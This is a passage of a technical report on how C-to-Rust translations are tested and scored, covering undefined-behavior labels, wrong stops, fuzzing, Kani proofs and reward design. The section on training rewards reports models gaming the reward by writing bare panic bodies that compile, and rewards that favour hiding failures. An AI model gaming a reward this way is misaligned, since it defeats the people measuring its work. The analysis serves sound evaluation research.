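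AddressSanitizer places guard zones around objects, so an index far out of range can jump over the zone and land in another live object. An optimizing compiler may also remove a faulty operation before the sanitizer can check it, which is a reason to include an unoptimized build.

Each missed error makes the C program look as if it has a proper result. If the Rust program panics on the same input, the harness reports a wrong stop even though the panic was allowed. A person should therefore read the C code for that input before rejecting a translation for a wrong stop.

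Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. The C version of `uniq`, a command-line tool that removes repeated lines, adds zero to a null pointer on every input it reads. This is UB in C17, an edition of the C standard, so Hassnain didn't count a translation of `uniq` that crashes with a segmentation fault as a failure. That is correct under the strict rule, but it also means that no translation of this `uniq` could ever fail. People use the tool every day, and a project replacing it would surely want to reject the crashing version. It can do so by recording that it treats this one operation as harmless and labeling the inputs accordingly.

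Careful judges can still disagree about which cases to count. In Hassnain's study, a language-model assistant sorted the failures, and an author then judged 12 of them without seeing the assistant's labels. The two agreed on the cause of all nine faults in the sample but disagreed on whether to count 2 of the 12 cases.

### A labeled run of `mean`

The following run is invented to show the procedure at work. It has 1,000 inputs, of which 900 are defined and 100 are UB inputs, and overflow checks are on. Of the defined inputs, 200 contain a negative element that the function reaches, and none of those 200 has a correct result of 0. The parent process records the following:

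| Recorded by the harness | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit status 0 | 900 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Exit status 101 | 100 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Panics in the log | 100 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| End marker received | 900 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 |

Judged by exit status alone, variants C and D look perfect and the plain translation, variant A, has 100 failures. The C labels and the returned values reverse that:

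| Verdict | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match on a defined input | 900 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Wrong stop | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Wrong result | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Permitted on a UB input | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Variant A panics on 100 inputs, all of them UB. Variant B panics on the same 100 and on 200 defined inputs. Variant C returns 0 on all 300 of these inputs, which is wrong for the 200 defined ones. Variant D exits with status 0 on all 300.

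The verdicts depend much more on the labels than on the build profile. If AddressSanitizer missed ten of the reads past the end, variant A would appear to have ten wrong stops. With overflow checks off, variant A would return a wrapped number instead of panicking when the sum overflows, but its column in the second table would stay the same.

### How TRACTOR tests translations

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the translators in DARPA's program and publishes the benchmarks, according to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*. In the laboratory's *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, each test supplies arguments, standard input and environment variables, and lists the expected output, standard error and return code. For a library, the test gives the state to pass in and the state expected back. The newer test format also compares the files that a program creates, changes or deletes.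 Participants received some of the C programs six months before the evaluation and had no advance knowledge of the others.

These tests can detect most wrong stops in whole programs, because a panic changes the return code and usually standard error. The format has no separate field for a signal, and it uses the return code only for executables. The tests can therefore detect a panic in a library only by checking whether the library returns the expected state.

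A field called `has_ub` describes any known undefined behavior (UB), and the test tool skips every test that has this field. The laboratory assesses those cases separately and informally. However, its stated definition of correctness is stricter than refinement. Under the rule "C means what LLVM does", a translation should reproduce whatever the compiled C program consistently prints, even if the output comes from UB. Variant A would be wrong under this rule to panic on [2147483647, 1], because the compiled program usually returns -1073741824.

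The same document describes a crash with an error message as one reasonable way to handle UB, and a silent change of behavior as the worst way. It is hard to see how an automatic score could reflect both positions. For now, skipping the marked tests avoids the conflict.

Some cases have probably gone unmarked. *Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) traces three of the translator ACTOR's failures on TRACTOR's hidden tests to undefined behavior (UB) in the C code. One program used the wrong type with `scanf`, another passed `atoi` an out-of-range number, and a third wrote past the end of an array. ACTOR is instructed to produce byte-identical output and not to fix bugs, but Schesch and Ernst note that no Rust program can be guaranteed to reproduce UB.

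### Intel's results on the second battery

TRACTOR's second set of test programs, or battery, contains 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each, by Arvinte and Cornelius's count. They exercise features such as untyped pointers, manual memory management and function pointers, and their tests check only defined behavior. (Schesch and Ernst list 86 cases for the same battery, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.) Intel's tool IDEAS translated the projects with two models, once without running any tests and once with test results as feedback:

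| Model | Tests passed, no feedback | Projects passed, no feedback | Tests passed, with feedback | Projects passed, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.8% | 63 of 80 | 92.1% | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 73 of 80 | 99.4% | 75 of 80 |

A project counts as complete only if it passes all its tests, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 could pass 99% of the tests and still leave seven projects incomplete.

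Feedback added seven projects for GPT-5.4, which had the weaker result without it, and two for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The feedback and the final score appear to come from the same tests, so part of the gain may not carry over to other inputs. The figures also don't separate panics from wrong output.

Many C projects have no tests that IDEAS can use, so Arvinte and Cornelius tried the generated tests mentioned earlier. Claude Mythos Preview wrote these from the C code of the 68 libraries alone and could call only public functions. The test setup would have caught any undefined behavior. Branch coverage had a mean of 88.28% and a median of 91.18%, and the mean cost was $13.20 per library. The two libraries with the lowest coverage had code that no public function could reach. When IDEAS used the generated tests as feedback, it did as well as with tests written by experts.

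That is a strong result for tests that take little effort, but branch coverage of the C code is little evidence that the tests reach stops that exist only in the Rust code. `mean` has a single branch, the loop condition, and the input [2, 4, 9] with n = 3 takes it both ways, so one test reaches 100% branch coverage. Variants A, B, C and D all pass that test. Variant B panics on a negative number because of a branch that isn't in the C code. Measuring coverage of the Rust code as well would show that no test had reached that panic.

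Leaving out UB inputs also means the tests can't show whether such an input leads to a panic, an error value, an invented number or the original vulnerability. A translation that reads past the end of the array through unsafe code could match variant A exactly on the 900 defined inputs in the run above. Checking how a translation handles UB inputs requires a second set of tests made up of those inputs, with the project's chosen behavior as the expected result.

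### Searching for wrong stops with a fuzzer

Rust fuzzers treat a panic like a crash and store the input that caused it, according to *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026). Every stored input is worth investigating in an ordinary Rust program, but a tester checking a translation first has to run each one through the sanitized C program, because many of the panics may be permitted.

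Flourine, from 2024, was an early tool for fuzzing a program and its Rust translation together. Eniser, Zhang and colleagues used it on 408 C and Go code samples in *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs*. The fuzzer generates an input as Rust data, converts it to JSON for the original program, runs both versions and compares their final states. A translation passed if five minutes of fuzzing found no difference. The tests covered 97% of lines on average. The best model translated 47% of the samples, though all the models tested are now long outdated.

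Flourine's definition of a correct translation requires equal results for every input state, with no exception for UB. Taken literally, this means that every panic on a UB input is an error if the C program returns. Hassnain's study shows that three of the translations in Flourine's published files panic on overflow where the C program's result is defined. According to its logs, Flourine had correctly rejected all three, but its researchers released them among the successes.

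Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2026) use a more lenient rule in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, which tests a translation system on 50 C files, 30 of them from Bosch's automotive software. A run-time error that occurs in the Rust code but not in the C code counts as a difference and is sent back to the model. Otherwise, fuzzing continues.

Under this rule, a Rust panic is acceptable if the C program also crashes, but undefined behavior doesn't always cause a crash. For `mean` with n = 0, the C program crashes on x86 and usually returns 0 on 64-bit ARM, so the same Rust panic would be acceptable on one machine and an error on the other. With n = 4 and a three-element array, the C program usually returns some number, so the permitted panic counts as an error on both machines. Compiling the C program with sanitizers would fix this. The rule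 can also hide a real difference, such as a Rust panic where the C program aborts on purpose with a different message.

Random inputs are a poor test of `mean`. If the generator draws `n` from all 32-bit integers, about half the values are negative, and for those the C function returns 0. Almost all the rest exceed the array's length and cause UB. A useful generator picks an array first, then chooses most values of `n` between 1 and its length, with a few zero, negative and oversized values. The arrays should include small elements, negative ones and some near the limits of an `int`.

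Several faults in Hassnain's study were on tiny or unusual inputs:

- A program translated by AdaTrans panics at n = 1, a value that its fuzzer never tried.
- A translation of the compression program bzip2 panics on a file of one byte.
- A translation of another compressor, Zopfli, writes nothing for an empty file, where the C program writes a final block. According to the paper on that translation, it had passed a million random inputs, but the shortest had 10 characters.
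- Nine of ACTOR's accepted translations crash on text that isn't valid UTF-8 or when an expected item is missing.

Hassnain's own inputs came from fixed scripts. The integer inputs were the ends of each range, powers of two and their neighbors, and some values in between. The inputs for programs were empty, binary and very large files, missing files, and directories. A tester can generate these in seconds and should run them before any long random search.

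### Adversarial test writers

A language model can also look for awkward inputs by reading the code. ACTOR does this in its validation step, where an agent writes tests that compare the Rust translation with the C program. Schesch and Ernst warn that the agent tends to test the paths it already understands. An agent that misread the C code while translating it may repeat the mistake in its tests. This is a good reason to have a separate model write them.

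*Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes TRAIL, a system that tests and revises the advice its translator uses, such as a rule for turning a C pointer and length into a Rust slice. A Challenger agent writes a small C program meant to break the rule, along with a Rust interface and assertions for the expected behavior. A Translator agent follows the rule to translate the program, and TRAIL runs `cargo test`. If the test fails, a third agent revises the rule, and TRAIL keeps the revision only if the same challenge then passes.

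With GPT-5.4-mini, TRAIL passed all the tests for 69 of the 100 projects in CRUST-Bench, compared with 63 without the adversarial rounds. The experiment doesn't show how many of the extra passes came from removing wrong stops.

TRAIL treats a panic as a test failure that it should repair. Before it uses a challenge, it checks that the C program runs but does not check for UB. Suppose a challenge calls `mean` with n = 4 on three elements and asserts the number that the compiled C program happened to return. A translation that panics would fail, and TRAIL might revise a sound rule about bounds checks to make the test pass. Compiling each challenge with sanitizers before using it would prevent most such mistakes. Because TRAIL relies on `cargo test`, it could also mistake an early exit with status 0 for a pass.

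Hassnain also mentions ACToR (unrelated to ACTOR), which searches adversarially for inputs that make the C and Rust programs behave differently. That is closer to what an acceptance test needs, because it looks for faults in the translation itself.

### Testing the harness with planted stops

If a search finds no wrong stops, either there are none or the harness can't detect them. Hassnain measured how well harnesses detect bugs by planting one small bug at a time in translations that agreed with the C program, for example by changing an operator or adding one to a constant. The harnesses caught between 20% and 91% of the bugs, depending on the translator under test. The lowest figure was for four command-line tools, where most of the missed bugs were in code that no test input had executed. Of the 34 translation systems in Hassnain's survey, only one had tested its own check on translations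 known to be wrong.

A tester can plant stops in the same way. For `mean`, variants B, C and D already serve as planted faults, and a harness that accepts any of them isn't ready for a real translation. In a larger program, the tester can insert a panic, a call to `process::exit(0)` and a caught panic with a default value at random places, one at a time. The share of these that the harness misses estimates the share of similar stops it would miss. Real wrong stops may be harder to find, since they tend to occur on unusual inputs that both the translator and the tester overlooked.

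## Turning panics into a score

A benchmark or training run needs a number for each translation, and there are several ways to get one from its panics. The easiest is to count panic sites, the places in the source where a panic could start. These are indexing, arithmetic that can overflow or divide by zero, and calls to `panic!`, `unwrap` and `expect`. A tester can also run the program and count the panics that occur. The wrong-stop rate takes more work, because the tester must also run the C program and find out which inputs it has defined behavior on.

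```
panic-site density = 1,000 × panic sites / lines of code
raw panic rate     = panics / runs
wrong-stop rate    = wrong stops / defined inputs tested
failure rate       = (wrong stops + wrong results + missed stops + hangs)
                     / defined inputs tested
```

The failure rate includes everything that can go wrong on a defined input, including a missed stop, where the C program aborts on purpose but the Rust program keeps running. The last two rates both exclude inputs on which the C program timed out.

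For the four variants of `mean` and the invented run of 1,000 inputs, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panic sites in the source | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Runs that ended in a panic | 100 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong-stop rate | 0/900 | 200/900 (22.2%) | 0/900 | 200/900 (22.2%) |
| Failure rate | 0/900 | 200/900 (22.2%) | 200/900 (22.2%) | 200/900 (22.2%) |

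Variant D has no panic sites because it calls `process::exit` instead. Variants A and B both have three because the fault in B is an `assert!`, which isn't on the list. Adding `assert!` to the list would separate them, but D would still look best.

The raw panic count gives a misleading ranking here. It puts C and D first, although both hide their failures, and it counts 100 panics against variant A that refinement permits. Counting from the panic log instead of exit statuses raises C's count to 300, but D's stays at 0 and A's at 100.

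The wrong-stop rate is fair to variant A but does not count variant C's failures. Changing one line turns variant B into variant C and lowers the rate from 22.2% to zero, but the same 200 inputs still fail. A single score therefore has to count both wrong stops and wrong values, or a translator can improve its score by turning one into the other.

B, C and D have the same failure rate. B would still be the best choice of the three, because its failures are visible and a caller can respond to them. Whether C or D is worse depends on the program. C passes a wrong number on to whatever uses it, while D ends the whole process and reports success.

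The failure rate depends heavily on the inputs. Adding 9,100 lists of positive numbers to the run would cut variant B's rate from 22.2% to 2% with no change to the code, so two translations are comparable only on the same inputs. A translator that knows the inputs can also write special cases for them, which is a reason to keep the scoring set hidden. The rate measures how often users would meet a fault, not how many faults there are. All 200 of variant B's failures come from a single `assert!`. Someone planning repairs should count distinct panic locations, which the panic log already records.

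### Counting panic sites in the source

Published evaluations often include static counts. *SACTOR* (2025) measures a translator by its success on tests, the number of alerts from Clippy (Rust's standard linter), and the share of code inside `unsafe` blocks or functions. Only the tests would count heavily against a stub that panics on every call.

Clippy can find most panic sites if the relevant checks, called lints, are enabled. emschwartz.me's *Your Clippy Config Should Be Stricter* lists them, including `unwrap_used`, `indexing_slicing` and `panic`. Lints such as `unwrap_used` are in the "restriction" group, which is off by default, so an ordinary Clippy run misses most panic sites. The Rust Project's *Clippy’s Lints* recommends picking lints from this group one at a time rather than enabling the whole group, because they are very strict.

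That probably explains an odd result in *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust*. Tadesse and colleagues compared four Rust versions of seven GNU command-line programs: `cat`, `head`, `pwd`, `split`, `tail`, `truncate` and `uniq`. Three versions came from the translators C2Rust, C2SaferRust and TranslationGym, and volunteers on the uutils project wrote the fourth by hand. They sorted Clippy's 803 lints into 18 categories, including runtime panic risks, and ran Clippy on all the code. They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to look for problems in the same categories.

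Clippy reported no panic risks at all in any of the four versions. GPT-4o reported many, including some in the human code.

Tadesse and colleagues argue that Clippy reports zeros because it looks for patterns in idiomatic Rust, so it misses problems in C-style code or reports them under another label. This is a good explanation for raw pointers but a weaker one for panics. A human-written function printed in the paper calls `unwrap` on an ordinary Rust `Result`, and TranslationGym's `xrealloc` calls `panic!` directly. Clippy's `unwrap_used` and `panic` lints should flag these calls, so both lints were most likely off. A zero from a linter is evidence only if the person who ran it names the lints that were on.

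The human-written function also contains a harmless panic site. It tests whether a file supports seeking, and calls `unwrap` on a result only after checking that the result isn't an error. That call cannot panic, but a static count gives it the same weight as a call that panics on half of all inputs.

GPT-4o's warnings also need some caution. It sometimes made up categories outside the 18, such as "inconsistency" (8 times) and "magic_numbers" (6 times). The paper says that a warning isn't the same as a defect and treats the counts only as relative signs of risk. A current model would probably do better, but its answers about which panics an input can reach would still be guesses.

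Then there is the problem of size. The four versions differ greatly in length, so Tadesse and colleagues report warnings per 1,000 lines. Suppose that each version of a program had exactly ten panic sites:

| Version | Lines in `cat` | Density in `cat` | Lines in `pwd` | Density in `pwd` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2Rust | 7,460 | 1.3 | 5,859 | 1.7 |
| C2SaferRust | 7,280 | 1.4 | 5,733 | 1.7 |
| TranslationGym | 2,575 | 3.9 | 1,879 | 5.3 |
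| Human | 890 | 11.2 | 163 | 61.3 |

Measured by panics per line, the human `pwd` would look 36 times as risky as C2Rust's, purely because it is shorter. The line counts include comments and attributes, so a translator could halve its panic density by padding the file. The total number of panics is the fairer comparison for translations of the same C program.

A translator can also lower the total without making the program better. Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.INDEXING_SLICING*, a copy of the official text for that lint, suggests replacing `x[100]` with `x.get(100)`, and adding `unwrap()` if the programmer wants a panic. `x.get(100).unwrap()` panics on the same inputs as `x[100]`, but a count of indexing no longer includes it. Using `unwrap_or(&0)` instead removes the panic from every count but substitutes an invented value.

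Static counts of panic sites work better as a list of places to test. For each site, the tester either explains why no input can reach the panic, or finds one that does and checks whether C defines the program's behavior on that input.

### How much a clean run proves

Variant A had no failures on 900 defined inputs, but its true failure rate could still be above zero. A confidence interval can limit how high it might be. *CINDER*, a thesis from Vanderbilt University, describes a tool that reports the share of tests a C-to-Rust translation passed, k out of n, with an exact Clopper–Pearson interval. The interval gives the range of true pass rates that fit the result.

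When there are no failures, the calculation is short. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives a one-sided limit of about 0.3% for n = 1,000 and about 0.33% for variant A's 900 inputs. The limit is approximately 3/n. A two-sided 95% interval for 1,000 clean runs is slightly wider and reaches 0.37%.

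At a rate of 0.3%, a server that handles a million requests a day would stop wrongly 3,000 times a day. To get the limit down to 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 defined inputs without a failure. If a tenth of the generated inputs cause UB, as in the `mean` run, the tester has to generate more than 33,000.

The limit holds only if the inputs are independent random draws from the inputs users will supply. A thousand small edits of one file are far from independent. Edge cases that a tester picks by hand are very useful for finding faults, but they don't belong in n because they aren't random draws.

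Rare inputs are a bigger problem. If the generator never makes arrays longer than 100 elements, it can't reveal the panic at exactly 4,096 elements mentioned earlier, however long it runs. The 0.3% limit applies only to the generator's inputs, so it doesn't help a user with 4,096 readings. Attackers are worse still, because someone who knows the bad input can send it every time. For programs that read untrusted data, what matters is whether any bad input exists, and testing a sample can't rule that out.

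CINDER also tries to prove the two versions equal with Z3, an automatic logic solver, and combines the proof and test results into an overall confidence score. The weights are adjustable, and the tool can show how sensitive the score is to them. This kind of averaging needs care because a translation is wrong if the solver finds a defined input on which the Rust program fails, however many random tests the program has passed.

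### Proving that a function cannot panic

Kani is a free tool from Amazon Web Services that can prove, within stated limits, that no input makes a program panic. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Kani*. The user writes a harness that looks like a unit test but leaves the input values unspecified. Kani unrolls each loop up to a fixed number of times and turns the program and its checks into one large logical formula. A solver then looks for input values that would make a check fail. If it finds some, Kani reports them. If there are none, no input allowed by the harness causes a panic.

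A harness for `mean` could look like this:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
#[kani::unwind(5)]
fn mean_does_not_panic() {
    let a: [i32; 4] = kani::any();
    let n: i32 = kani::any();
    kani::assume(defined(&a, n));
    mean(&a, n);
}
```

The tester has to write the helper `defined`, which returns true when `n` is nonzero and at most 4, and every partial sum fits in an `i32`. Without it, Kani would report variant A for panicking on UB inputs. With it, variant A should pass, and variant B should fail on an array with a negative element. Variant C should fail too, because Kani treats every panic as a failed check, even one the program would later catch.

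Variant D should pass Kani's checks. Kani's *Soundness* lists them, including overflow, division by zero, array bounds and every kind of panic, but an early exit isn't a panic. A reviewer can catch early exits by searching for `process::exit` first.

Kani is good at finding failures on the rare inputs that sampling misses. In s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of the network protocol QUIC, a function works out how many bytes of data fit in a packet. More than ten minutes of fuzzing, or 16,777,216 runs, found nothing wrong. Kani found a failing assertion in 20 seconds, according to Delmas and colleagues. The assertion failed only near the size at which a length field grows from one byte to two.

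Another case is closer to translation. Cedar, a language for access rules, already had differential tests against a formal model of how it should behave, but Kani also found that one of its functions could panic when searching for a multi-byte character. These projects chose to use or try Kani, so they don't show how often it would help elsewhere.

A proof covers only the inputs its assumptions allow. Delmas and colleagues warn that `assume(false)` excludes every input, so any proof succeeds. Less obvious mistakes exclude only some inputs. If someone assumes that no element is negative, variant B passes. If `defined` requires `n` to be positive, the proof no longer covers n = -2, where the C function returns 0. When a translator supplies both the code and the harness, the reviewer has to read the assumptions as carefully as the code.

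The harness above also covers only arrays of four elements. For longer loops, the formula can become too large to solve. When Delmas and colleagues used Kani to check a short function that computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers, it hadn't finished after an hour. They then added a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. With the invariant, Kani needed to examine only two passes and finished in 0.54 seconds. In Hifitime, a Rust library for precise timekeeping, 57 of 158 automatically generated harnesses exceeded a 60-second limit. A score shouldn't count such a timeout as a proof.

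Kani checks only sequential code, so it can't rule out faults that involve several threads. It also can't follow a call into C unless the user writes a stand-in for the C function, so it can't compare a translation directly with the original.

The most important limit is that a function can be wrong without panicking. A version of `mean` that always returns 0 would pass the harness. Hifitime's author, for example, began with harnesses that checked only for panics, which found eight kinds of bug that 78 tests had missed. Delmas and colleagues later added statements of what the functions should return, with an AI coding assistant doing much of the writing, and found six more bugs. One function subtracted where it should have added, so it returned wrong values for negative time spans longer than a century, and an existing test expected the wrong value. Two of the other bugs were panics that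 the earlier harnesses had missed.

A score should therefore report a proof of panic freedom separately, with its limits, for example "no panic on defined inputs, arrays of four elements". For a translation, the proof is most useful when the failure rate is also low, because the failure rate counts wrong values, which the proof does not cover.

### Panics in a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces translations, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model can learn to exploit any difference between scoring well and translating correctly. Three obvious ways to score panics, aborts and early exits are a hard gate, a weighted penalty and a separate availability score.

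A hard gate gives 1 if the translation matches the C program on every defined input and 0 otherwise. Nothing can make up for a wrong stop, which is right for acceptance. In training it gives little guidance, because a translation with one failure gets the same 0 as one that always panics. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares several attempts at the same task:

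advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If every attempt gets 0, none is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from the task.

A weighted penalty keeps partial credit and subtracts something for panics. Let m be the share of defined inputs on which the translation matches C, which is 1 for variant A and 0.78 for the others. The table compares several rewards:

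| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| m − raw panic rate | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| m − 3 × raw panic rate | 0.70 | -0.12 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| m − wrong-stop rate | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| m alone | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| m, with silent failures counted twice | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Subtracting the raw panic rate rewards a model for hiding failures. A model that has written variant B can raise its reward from 0.48 to 0.78 by catching the panic, without correcting the output for any input. With a weight of 3, variants C and D, which hide their failures, score higher than variant A, the correct translation. This happens at any weight above about 2.2, because A is penalized for its 100 permitted panics while C and D receive no penalty.

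Penalizing only wrong stops ranks A first again, but B would still score higher by becoming C. With m alone, all failures count equally, and hiding one doesn't raise the score.

Counting silent failures twice, as in the last row, makes a panic score better than a silent failure. This suits a reviewer who is ranking finished translations. In training, however, a model would lose less by writing a panic for a difficult branch than by attempting a translation that gets some values wrong, so it might learn not to attempt such branches. Equal weights favor neither kind of failure, and m alone is probably the best default for training.

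An availability score is useful for the UB inputs, which m leaves out. Suppose a project has decided that `mean` should return an error on them. The version that returns a `Result` returns an error on all 100 UB inputs in the run, so it would score 100 out of 100, while variant A panics on all of them and would score 0. Both match C on every defined input, so the failure rate can't distinguish them, but a server's users would notice the difference. The score makes sense only for translations that have already passed the hard gate, since a function that returns an error for every input would also get 100.

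### What published rewards count

Two 2026 papers train models for C-to-Rust translation with GRPO, and neither reward has a separate term for panics.

In *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) score a translation by adding, with equal weight, 1/(1 + the number of compiler errors) and the share of unit tests passed. Running the code wasn't feasible for 310 of the 2,680 training tasks, so for those they replace the test share with CodeBLEU, a measure of how closely the code resembles a reference translation.

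Feng and colleagues also tried training on the compiler part alone. On 145 test functions, 97.9% of the resulting model's translations compiled, but none were correct. The model had learned to write trivial bodies, such as a bare `panic!`, that compile but do nothing else. With both parts, 60.7% compiled and 43.5% were correct. They don't count how many of the trivial bodies panicked, but this is the clearest published case of a C-to-Rust model learning to stop instead of translating.

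Some of that incentive remains in the combined reward. On a task with unit tests, it works out like this:

| Output | Compiler part | Test part | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct translation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A bare `panic!` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct logic with one compiler error | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Before CodeBLEU is added, the panic gets twice the reward of a translation that is one fix away from correct. Adding CodeBLEU doesn't close the gap, because the model trained only to compile scored 45.9 out of 100 on CodeBLEU, against 65.4 for the model trained on both parts. If the reward puts CodeBLEU on a scale from 0 to 1, a trivial body would get about 1.46, and a typical good translation with one compiler error about 1.15. Training didn't collapse, presumably because correct translations got a higher reward than either and the model produced enough of them. On harder tasks, where correct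 attempts are rare, the model might learn to panic instead.

*Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Liu et al., 2026) avoids this problem. Its execution reward is -1 if the code doesn't compile or passes no tests, and otherwise the share of tests passed. A bare `panic!` therefore gets the lowest possible execution reward on any task where the C program returns a result. The other half of the total reward comes from a second model that rates the translator's reasoning. An earlier stage, which searches for good training examples, gives +1 if all tests pass and -1 if any fails.

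Both papers treat a panic on a tested input like any other failed test. Variants B and C would get the same reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding a panic. In that respect, this scoring is better than a reward with a panic penalty.

The tests are the weak point in Luo and colleagues' reward. A language model writes five inputs for each C function, and the C program's outputs become the expected results. If the five inputs for `mean` were random draws from the defined inputs in the run, variant B would pass all five tests about 28% of the time, since (7/9)⁵ ≈ 0.28. The model might do better than random draws if it deliberately included a negative number, or worse if it wrote five lists of only positive numbers.

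The procedure also has no step that removes UB inputs. Suppose one of the five inputs is n = 0 and the tests run on a 64-bit ARM machine, where the compiled C program usually returns 0. Variant A panics and gets 0.8, while Variant C returns 0 and gets 1.0 if the other four lists are positive. Checking the five inputs with sanitizers would remove most such cases and take very little compute.

The effect of reward design is hard to see in these numbers. Without the reward for reasoning, Luo and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 70.29% of 515 test programs right, compared with 71.07% with the full reward. The difference is four programs, and the exact 95% interval around the better score runs from about 67% to 75%.

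## Reading published success rates when studies count panics differently

The same panic can count as a success and as a failure within a single paper. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* tests four translation tools on 116 C programs with known memory errors. When a translation panics where the C program would have dereferenced a null pointer, one table counts the panic as a repaired bug. If C code can call the translated function, another table can count that panic as a new bug, because it might unwind into C. The researchers defend this in a footnote, saying that the first table shows whether the old vulnerability is still reachable and the second shows whether there is a new one.

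Readers who compare success rates from different papers rarely get a footnote explaining how each paper counts panics. *Security Risks of Transpiling C Programs to Rust* (Wu, Yang and Hua) counts a panic as a detected vulnerability. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a failed translation. *Translating C To Rust* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a difference from the C program. Hassnain counts it as a fault only if the C program has no undefined behavior on that input.

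Here is how each rule would treat some runs of `mean`:

| Run | Wu and colleagues | Farrukh and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Hassnain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A panics on [2, 4, 9] with n = 4 | Success | Failure | Difference | Not counted |
| Variant A panics on [2147483647, 1] in a dev build | Success | Failure | Difference | Not counted |
| Variant A returns -1073741824 for that input in a release build | Failure | Success | No difference | Not counted |
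| Variant B panics on [2, -4, 8] | Success | Failure | Difference | Fault |
| A version of `mean` doesn't compile | Success | Failure | Left out | Left out |

The third row assumes the expected result comes from the compiled C program. The first two columns have opposite values in every row. Only Hassnain's rule distinguishes variant B's wrong stop from variant A's permitted stops.

### Stops as detected vulnerabilities

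Wu and colleagues translated 25,183 small C programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of programs that each contain a known flaw. They translated each program once with the mechanical translator c2rust and once with OpenAI's GPT-4, then built the Rust in debug mode and ran it.

| Outcome | c2rust | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Statically rejected (doesn't compile) | 9,319 | 11,915 |
| Dynamically detected (crashes or panics) | 4,882 | 3,803 |
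| Silently executed (no visible error) | 10,982 | 9,465 |
| Rejected or detected | 56.4% | 62.4% |

The figures that make GPT-4 look like the safer translator count every translation that failed to compile as a caught vulnerability, whatever the error was, so a translator that always returned an empty file would score 100%. We can infer this rule from the totals, because the three outcomes add up to exactly 25,183 in each column.

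The runtime figure has a similar problem, because it includes crashes as well as panics. c2rust keeps the C program's raw pointers, so a null dereference can crash the Rust program just as it crashes the C program. Wu and colleagues ran the C programs too, but their detection rate still includes cases where both versions crash.

Some of the flaws in the collection, such as memory leaks and unused variables, aren't undefined behavior. A C program with an unused variable runs normally, so its translation should execute silently rather than panic.

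### Why a compile error is weak evidence

A compile error can reveal a real bug in the C program. The Rust compiler rejects a translation that uses a value after giving up ownership of it, and the matching C program may well have used memory after freeing it. But translations also fail to compile for many other reasons.

*C-to-Rust Fallacy* has the most direct evidence, since its 116 programs also come from Juliet. One of its four tools, CROWN, produced no translation that compiled, mainly because its output relies on experimental compiler features. CROWN would score 100% under Wu and colleagues' rule. The researchers then used Claude Sonnet 4 to fix each program based on the compiler's messages, with up to five attempts. After that, 105 of the 116 compiled, and only 4 of those had lost the original bug.

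Across all four tools, the fixes cut compile failures from 342 to 51 out of 464 translations. Of the 413 that then compiled, 177 still had the original bug. A fix might occasionally have brought back a bug that the compiler had caught, but many were as small as switching on a compiler feature.

*AdaTrans* (2026) similarly reports that c2rust's output failed to compile for 4 of 104 programming problems because the C code used nested functions or a kind of array initializer that Rust has no direct equivalent for, rather than because of a flaw.

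Wu and colleagues could have tested this using the corrected versions of the code that Juliet test cases typically include, but they used only the flawed versions. If the corrected versions failed to compile just as often, the rejections would not be evidence about the flaws. One strong hint that they would is that in the input validation category, all 1,994 of c2rust's translations failed to compile, against 966 of GPT-4's. The Rust compiler doesn't check whether a program validates its input, so it's more likely that those programs share some feature that c2rust can't translate.

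### What the silent programs were doing

Wu and colleagues also read a sample of the programs that ran silently, with 972 from c2rust and 959 from GPT-4 chosen at random within each category of flaw. They identify three causes but give no count for each. Some of these causes should worry a reviewer much more than others.

They call the first one semantic correction, meaning the translation removed the flaw. One C program reserves 10 bytes for ten integers, which need 40. The Rust version creates a vector of ten integers, so everything fits. The fixed program still counts against Rust as an undetected vulnerability.

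Such a fix can create another bug, though. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* shows c2rust making the same replacement inside an `if` block. In C, memory reserved this way lasts until the function returns, but Rust frees the vector at the end of the block, so the program then reads freed memory. Version 0.21.0 of c2rust fixed this, but Wu and colleagues used 0.20.0.

Behavioral masking means that a flaw remains but has no visible effect because Rust and C differ in memory layout, initialization or arithmetic. In one example, the C program adds 1 to the largest `int`, and the Rust version uses `wrapping_add`. Refinement permits the wrapped result, but whether it is harmless depends on what the program does with the number next.

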